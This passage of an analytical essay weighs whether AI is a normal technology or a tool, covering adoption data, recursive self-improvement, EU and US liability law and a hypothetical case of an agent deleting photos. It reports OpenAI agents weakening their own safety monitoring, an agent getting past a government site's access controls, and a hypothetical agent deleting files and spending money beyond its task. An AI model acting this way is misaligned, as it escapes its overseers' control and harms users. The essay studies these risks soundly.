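Electricity may be the wrong comparison even if AI is a tool. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) compares large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. These organize what people know, and they have affected society quite differently from steam or electricity.

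A price, for example, summarizes a lot of information while discarding most of it. A baker who sees that flour costs more can buy less without knowing about the drought abroad that raised the price. Similarly, a language model compresses an enormous amount of writing into a form that people can search, combine and rework. Someone who asks it for a job application letter draws on the work of thousands of earlier applicants and of the people who rated the model's answers.

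This comparison suggests problems that have little to do with superintelligence. Models are most accurate about what is common in their training data, so they could make culture more uniform. Writers depend on distributors, who profit from getting their work cheaply, and a few companies own the largest models. People eventually limited the damage from earlier technologies with institutions such as libel law, peer review and bank deposit insurance. Farrell and colleagues stress that people had to work to create these institutions.

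According to this account, large models are not agents, but the account gives only limited support to the idea that power stays with a tool's user. Markets and bureaucracies have no intentions, yet they shape people's lives, and often nobody fully controls them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks managed the economy using a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market. If AI resembles these institutions, people could gradually lose influence to it, as Kulveit and colleagues describe.

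Farrell and colleagues wrote that large models are no more like intelligent agents than library card catalogues are. The comparison suits a chatbot better than an AI agent, which can find its way around a blocked website. They allowed that future systems might be more like agents, and AI agents now meet at least the functional test of agency. A model that disproves a major conjecture has also done more than give people access to what others already knew. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) still calls it a "category error" to expect large models to turn into agents with motives of their own. Farrell and Shalizi may be right about motives, but a system can plan without having any.

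Planning is also the main reason to doubt the comparison with electricity, because an AI that plans could search for a way around its safeguards, while electric current can't search for a way past a fuse. Narayanan and Kapoor use the comparison mainly to predict how fast organizations will change, which depends little on whether the technology plans. But how easily people can control the technology depends a great deal on it.

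### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since

The greatest threat to the theory is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds even better AI. In the September 2025 clarification, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the field was nowhere close to it and that it wouldn't lead to superintelligence anyway, because of limits outside AI systems. But "AI as Normal Technology" concedes in a footnote that its whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected that if they were wrong, they would be completely wrong rather than slightly off.

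By 2026 they were treating the possibility more seriously. In the July keynote, Narayanan called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He still maintained that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The condition makes the framework easier to defend but less informative. It would cover most people's careers if the discontinuity were 30 years away, but hardly anything if it were two years away.

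In November, Kapoor and colleagues announced a nonprofit research organization called STABL, whose first agenda item is to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a growing gap in capabilities between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended tasks. Most tests of AI research ability use tasks that are easy to check. When Kapoor and colleagues had leading agents produce research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. This fits METR's finding that models designed no useful AI evaluations.

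They have also continued to focus on reliability. In a paper they co-wrote in February, they propose measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy because reliability has lagged behind, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026).

Evidence from inside the companies points to faster change. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, largely because of AI. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in May that Claude had written 80% of the code merged into its software. But someone still has to decide what to try, so writing most of the code doesn't amount to doing most of the research. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that AI does help to improve AI, but that this won't lead to a sudden takeoff. The rejected papers and METR's estimate are compatible if AI is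 already speeding up researchers' work but can't yet replace them.

### Adoption so far

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Over 60% of computing and publishing firms do. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of surveyed companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. Vinsel (2026) writes in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* that people are adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

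The figures fit the theory, since use is highest in the industries that can change fastest, and profits lag behind use. But McKinsey's 37% only counts companies, so it would stay the same even if AI's effect on each company's profit grew tenfold.

Slow adoption is also weak evidence against the rival view, because people who expect explosive change don't necessarily expect it to show up in company surveys yet. Suppose the chance of seeing figures like these in 2026 is 90% if the normal-technology view is right and 70% if the rival view is right. Someone who started out thinking the two views equally likely should now think the normal-technology view is about 56% likely.

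AI's progress on paid freelance projects looks like stronger evidence against the view that AI is a normal technology. The best agent's score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026, when Anthropic published the result in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. But the index measures capability, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to run ahead of use. The result counts more directly against their claim that we can learn little about professional work from benchmarks, because the projects were real jobs that clients had paid for. If clients started sending such jobs to agents instead of freelancers, that would be evidence against slow adoption.

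AI companies have adopted AI in their own research very quickly, which shows that organizations don't always need decades to adopt a new technology. But these companies know their own systems, have plenty of computing power and need nobody's approval to use AI in their work, while most other organizations face more obstacles.

### What would settle the matter

| | Strong evidence that AI is a normal technology | Strong evidence that it isn't |
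|---|---|---|
| Adoption | AI can do most office work for ten years, and companies still reorganize no faster than they did for computers. | Hospitals, banks and courts hand their main decisions to AI within a year or two of its becoming able to make them. |
| AI research | Companies automate AI research completely, and the rest of the economy changes hardly any faster. | Automated research produces much better systems, which spread through most industries within months. |
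| People using AI | Experts with AI keep outperforming AI alone at forecasting and planning. | AI alone wins by a growing margin, and experts who overrule it usually make the result worse. |
| Control | Far more capable agents work for years under audits and limited permissions without more serious accidents. | An agent under good controls acquires money or computing power and keeps it despite its owner's efforts. |

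Full automation of AI research would be the most informative event, because Narayanan and Kapoor think it would increase the chance that they are wrong. If it happened and medicine, law and construction still took decades to change, their account of adoption would be very hard to dispute.

Waiting for decisive evidence about control is risky, because an agent that its owner couldn't stop might do great damage first. Smaller failures could provide evidence earlier. If companies published how often agents got past their permissions, along with the total number of runs, outsiders could see whether the rate was rising as agents became more capable. OpenAI's public list leaves out the total number of runs.

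## Responsibility, law and the word "tool"

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to take more care once they have to answer for the harm they cause. Some defenders of the instrument view worry that calling AI an agent will help companies avoid responsibility. For them, "AI is a tool" is mainly about how people ought to treat AI, and it could be good advice even if AI acts on its own.

### The case for treating AI as a tool

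The computer scientist Joanna Bryson made an early, blunt case for treating robots as tools in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010). She uses "slaves" to mean servants that people own, which she considers harmless as long as nobody dehumanizes a person. People design, own and operate robots, and they determine robots' goals, if only indirectly by deciding how a robot learns. Bryson concludes that responsibility should work as it does for any other tool. The operator normally answers for damage, and can sue the manufacturer if poor workmanship caused it.

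If people could blame the robot, the organization behind it would escape blame. Bryson compares this to blaming the abuse at Abu Ghraib prison on a few "bad apples" among the guards, when ultimate responsibility lay with the chain of command. She also gives the example of an unstaffed railway station. If the six o'clock train on a Sunday morning fails to stop, nobody is there to apologize or find the passengers a taxi to the airport. The railway saves on wages but lowers its standard of service from what a person could reasonably do to what a machine can do. In Princeton CITP's *Robots don't threaten, but may be useful threats*, Bryson adds that talk of "killer robots" protects the people and organizations responsible.

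None of this requires machines to be passive. Bryson's 2010 chapter calls a digital assistant that listens and talks "an agent, an actor". Her *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* argues that AI's place in society is a normative question, because people make both the machines and the ethical systems. She concludes that people are obliged not to build AI that they would owe obligations to.

Margaryan cites the philosophers Ober and Tasioulas (2024). In *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, they follow Aristotle in thinking that people flourish by using their capacities for reason, communication and social life. They therefore argue that AI should be an "intelligent tool" that helps people use these capacities, at work for example, without systematically replacing them. They also propose a qualified right to a human decision. Under this right, AI could not make certain decisions at all, and people could opt out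 of others or appeal against them.

Aristotle defended slavery by arguing that some people were slaves by nature. Ober and Tasioulas take the failure of that defence as a warning that it is dangerous to use beings with intellects comparable to ours as instruments. They want developers not to create such beings, and Bryson agrees. If somebody did create one, it would no longer be good advice to treat it as a tool.

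"Machines are tools, not persons," Pope Leo XIV told a meeting of AI scientists at the Vatican on 30 October 2026, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. He warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity". In the official text, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026), he also calls for independent supervision, clear accountability and remedies for harm.

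Legal personhood for AI could shield companies from liability. Suppose a delivery firm's AI is a legal person that owns nothing, and it causes £50,000 of damage. If only the AI is liable, the victim wins in court but collects nothing, and the firm keeps its profits. Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems own property, but that helps the victim only if this system has £50,000 or insurance. Lawmakers could also make the AI a legal person and keep the firm liable. The concern about shielding companies is therefore a strong argument against personhood that replaces human liability, but a much weaker one against other kinds.

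### AI as a product in European law

European lawmakers have chosen to treat AI as a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly includes software among the products whose makers must pay for damage caused by defects. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that companies first market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

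Victims have to show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove negligence. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts consider how the company presents the product, how people could foreseeably use it and whether it can keep learning after it is sold.

Most claimants might be unable to prove a defect in a neural network, so the directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

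A company can't use its terms and conditions to escape liability to victims, but it can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. AI companies may well try this defence, since they often can't explain their models' behaviour.

The directive leaves out much of the damage that agents are likely to do. Only individuals can claim, and professional data isn't covered, so if an agent deletes a firm's live database, the firm has to rely on its contract or on other national law. The directive covers lost money only when the loss results from injury, property damage or lost personal data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details would bear any losses themselves.

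It is also unclear which online products the directive covers. According to the European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime*, it covers software that people use over the internet but not genuine services, and the line between them is hard to draw. The directive leaves another gap for accidents before release, because a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it neither marketed the product nor put it into service. Some of the worst recent incidents happened during training or testing.

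The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that those incidents have revived the idea, and members of the European Parliament disagree about it. A Green member who supports new rules said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

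### American laws on autonomy and personhood

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars the excuse that worries Bryson: someone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*.

Nobody had yet tested this defence in court. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis written for lawmakers, calls the bill largely preemptive. It gives the example of a company that sells navigation software for driverless cars without testing how it handles construction zones. A car reaches an unmarked road closure, accelerates and injures a pedestrian. The company is liable because it skipped the tests, and it can't avoid liability by saying that the AI "decided" to accelerate.

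TechNet, an industry group, objected that the bill would make companies liable for any harm involving AI, however careful they had been. The final text doesn't go that far. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it or that somebody else was partly to blame.

*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts bills in twelve states since 2022 that deny AI consciousness, legal personhood or both. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have such laws, and Tennessee's legislature had passed a bill denying AI personhood by April 2026, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, said that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", as quoted in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood*.

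The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would go further and declare AI systems "nonsentient". Critics in News From The States' *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing future* object that the bill would rule on a metaphysical question. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) calls such laws premature. Declaring a system nonsentient doesn't change whether it is sentient, although legislators can decide who may own property or sue.

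Denying AI personhood doesn't determine who has to pay when it does damage. A hammer isn't a person, but the law still has to determine whether the carpenter or the manufacturer is liable for an injury. A Kentucky proposal would both confirm that AI isn't a person and stop people from using it to avoid criminal liability, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026).

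### One accident, three possible defendants

Suppose Lena, a photographer in France, buys an AI agent in 2027 and tells it to free up space on her computer by deleting duplicate pictures. A software company sells the agent under its own name, but it runs on another developer's model. The agent finds a folder Lena shares with her brother, mistakes 3,000 of his family photographs for duplicates and deletes them, along with pictures she took for a client. Nobody has a backup of the deleted pictures. The agent then uses Lena's stored card to buy €600 of online storage.

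The software company is the deployer here, and under the directive it counts as the manufacturer. The brother's photographs are personal data, so he can claim without proving that the company was careless. The court would also presume a defect if it considered deleting originals during a routine search for duplicates an obvious malfunction, which it might. But he may not get much, because the directive covers his material losses, such as the cost of trying to recover the files, while compensation for their sentimental value depends on national law.

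Lena is worse off because the directive covers neither her client's pictures, which are professional data, nor the €600, which is a purely financial loss. She would have to sue under her contract or other French law.

The model's developer may also be liable to the brother, as the maker of a defective component. It can avoid liability by proving that the software company's design was at fault, for example because that company had removed a step in which users confirm deletions. If both companies are liable, the brother can claim the full amount from either, and the companies can then agree how to split it.

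The directive doesn't make users liable, so the brother could sue Lena only under other laws. If she was careless, that wouldn't reduce what the companies owe him.

In a negligence case, such as one in California, much more would depend on what each of them should have foreseen.

| | What they might have had to foresee | What would count against them | What would help them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena, the user | An agent with access to a shared folder might delete files in it. | She ignored a clear warning about shared folders. | The company told her the agent never deleted originals. |
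| The software company, the deployer | Customers share folders, and the agent sometimes misjudges what is a duplicate. | It never tested the agent on shared folders and gave users no way to restore files. | It kept deleted files for 30 days, and Lena chose to erase them sooner. |
| The model's developer | Agents running on its model sometimes go beyond their task. | Its own tests had shown this, and it didn't tell customers. | It had warned customers to require approval for permanent deletions. |

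Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so it may not matter that nobody could have predicted the agent would delete these particular photographs. Public records of past incidents make foreseeability easier to prove. An OpenAI agent has already got past a government website's access controls to download hospital data, so a developer would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent exceeding its permissions.

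Lena's own mistakes could reduce her compensation. If a California court valued her lost work at $10,000 and found her 30% responsible, she would get $7,000.

The California law leaves judges a difficult line to draw. The software company can't argue that the agent acted autonomously, but it can offer the similar excuse that the agent behaved so strangely that no reasonable test would have revealed the problem. If judges accept this excuse readily, the ban on the autonomy defence will achieve little, but if they never accept it, companies will be liable even when they weren't at fault, as TechNet feared.

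Some people would hold Lena more responsible. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) assigns responsibility to whoever receives something and could have refused it. The company that builds an agent can reject what the model proposes, so it is responsible for acting on those proposals. The agent's owner has ultimate responsibility for the agent, and the end user for using the service at all. Yet Lena knows less about how the agent works than anyone else in the chain, and can do the least to make it safer.

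Burgess also warns against looking for a human scapegoat, because there may be no traceable link between an agent's decision and any particular person. That is a serious problem for assigning blame but less of one for compensation. A court applying the EU directive only has to find that the product was defective and identify the company that put its name on it, not the engineer whose choice led to the deletion.

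### What a legal label leaves open

A dog that bites a postman acts by itself. Many legal systems nevertheless treat the dog as property and make its keeper pay for some kinds of harm. The keeper pays because they chose to have the dog and are best placed to control it. These rules don't imply that a dog is a tool like a hammer. The European Law Institute's *Public Consultation on Civil Liability* considered liability for animals as a possible parallel for AI.

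Companies, by contrast, are legal persons that can own property, make contracts and be parties to lawsuits, but no company has a mind of its own apart from the people in it. Since a legal person doesn't need a mind, and something can act by itself without being a legal person, we can't infer how an AI system behaves from its legal status.

The comparison with animals helps decide who pays, but not how to divide moral blame. An essay published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute criticizes using dogs as a model for giving robots part of the moral responsibility. The keeper's liability doesn't depend on giving the dog any moral responsibility, since the keeper pays whether or not anyone blames the dog.

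The California law defines AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", but bars defendants from using that autonomy as a defense. So Harari could be right that AI is an agent in his sense, and Bryson could also be right that its makers and users should answer for it as they would for a tool.

### How developers describe their models

AI companies describe their products in ways that a toolmaker would not. *Claude's new constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but it also sets firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Claude should generally put safety first when its aims conflict, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Anthropic reasons that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. The Regulatory Review notes that the company has also called its model's moral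 status "deeply uncertain".

OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted that agents would "join the workforce". In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that the company thought the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. People usually attribute persistence to a worker or an animal. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, who wants AI to have no motives of its own, holds a view closer to Bryson's.

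These descriptions are weak evidence about what AI is. Anthropic and OpenAI know their models better than outsiders do, but they also stand to earn more by selling "a worker" than "a program". The descriptions may matter more in court. European judges have to consider how a company presents its product, so a company that advertises an agent as fit to work unattended raises the level of safety that customers are entitled to expect. Warning customers that a model may have flawed values is useful to them, but it also makes it harder for the company to argue later that it could not have foreseen the model's misbehaviour.

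### Human control as a promise between states

Governments also find it easier to agree that people should control AI than to specify what that control requires. Leo XIV wants decisions about life, freedom and the use of force to stay under "effective, informed and responsible" human oversight, and has urged states to work towards banning lethal autonomous weapons.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account was that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement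 released after the talks included this agreement.

Without a written text, neither country can show that the other has broken the agreement. Even a written promise of human involvement could guarantee very little human control. An officer who spends ten seconds approving each target an AI system proposes is involved in the decision, but may control it no better than the testers who missed most of Claude Code's dangerous commands.

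### Can the word "tool" make people careless?

El Louadi and Ben Romdhane think the word "instrument" gives people false comfort. Suppose a manager asks an AI agent to reduce the company's online storage bill. If the manager thinks of it as a tool, they may check only that the instruction is clear. Thinking of it as an agent may lead them to also ask what else it could do with the password it was given, such as deleting the backups.

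Bryson would reply that people set a machine's limits and should operate it within them. But AI agents have sometimes got around their limits, so an owner also has to plan for the limits to fail.

Dreyfuss and Raux found that a humanlike interface can also make people careless, though humanlike wording made little difference in Hou and colleagues' study. Neither study compared "tool" with "agent" or measured how carefully people supervise a system that can delete files. On this evidence, a chatbot's name and manner probably encourage misplaced trust more than the word "tool" does.

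A company doesn't have to treat an AI agent as the same kind of thing for every purpose. It can accept liability for the agent as it would for a machine, and still restrict the agent's access as it would for a new contractor whose references it hasn't checked.
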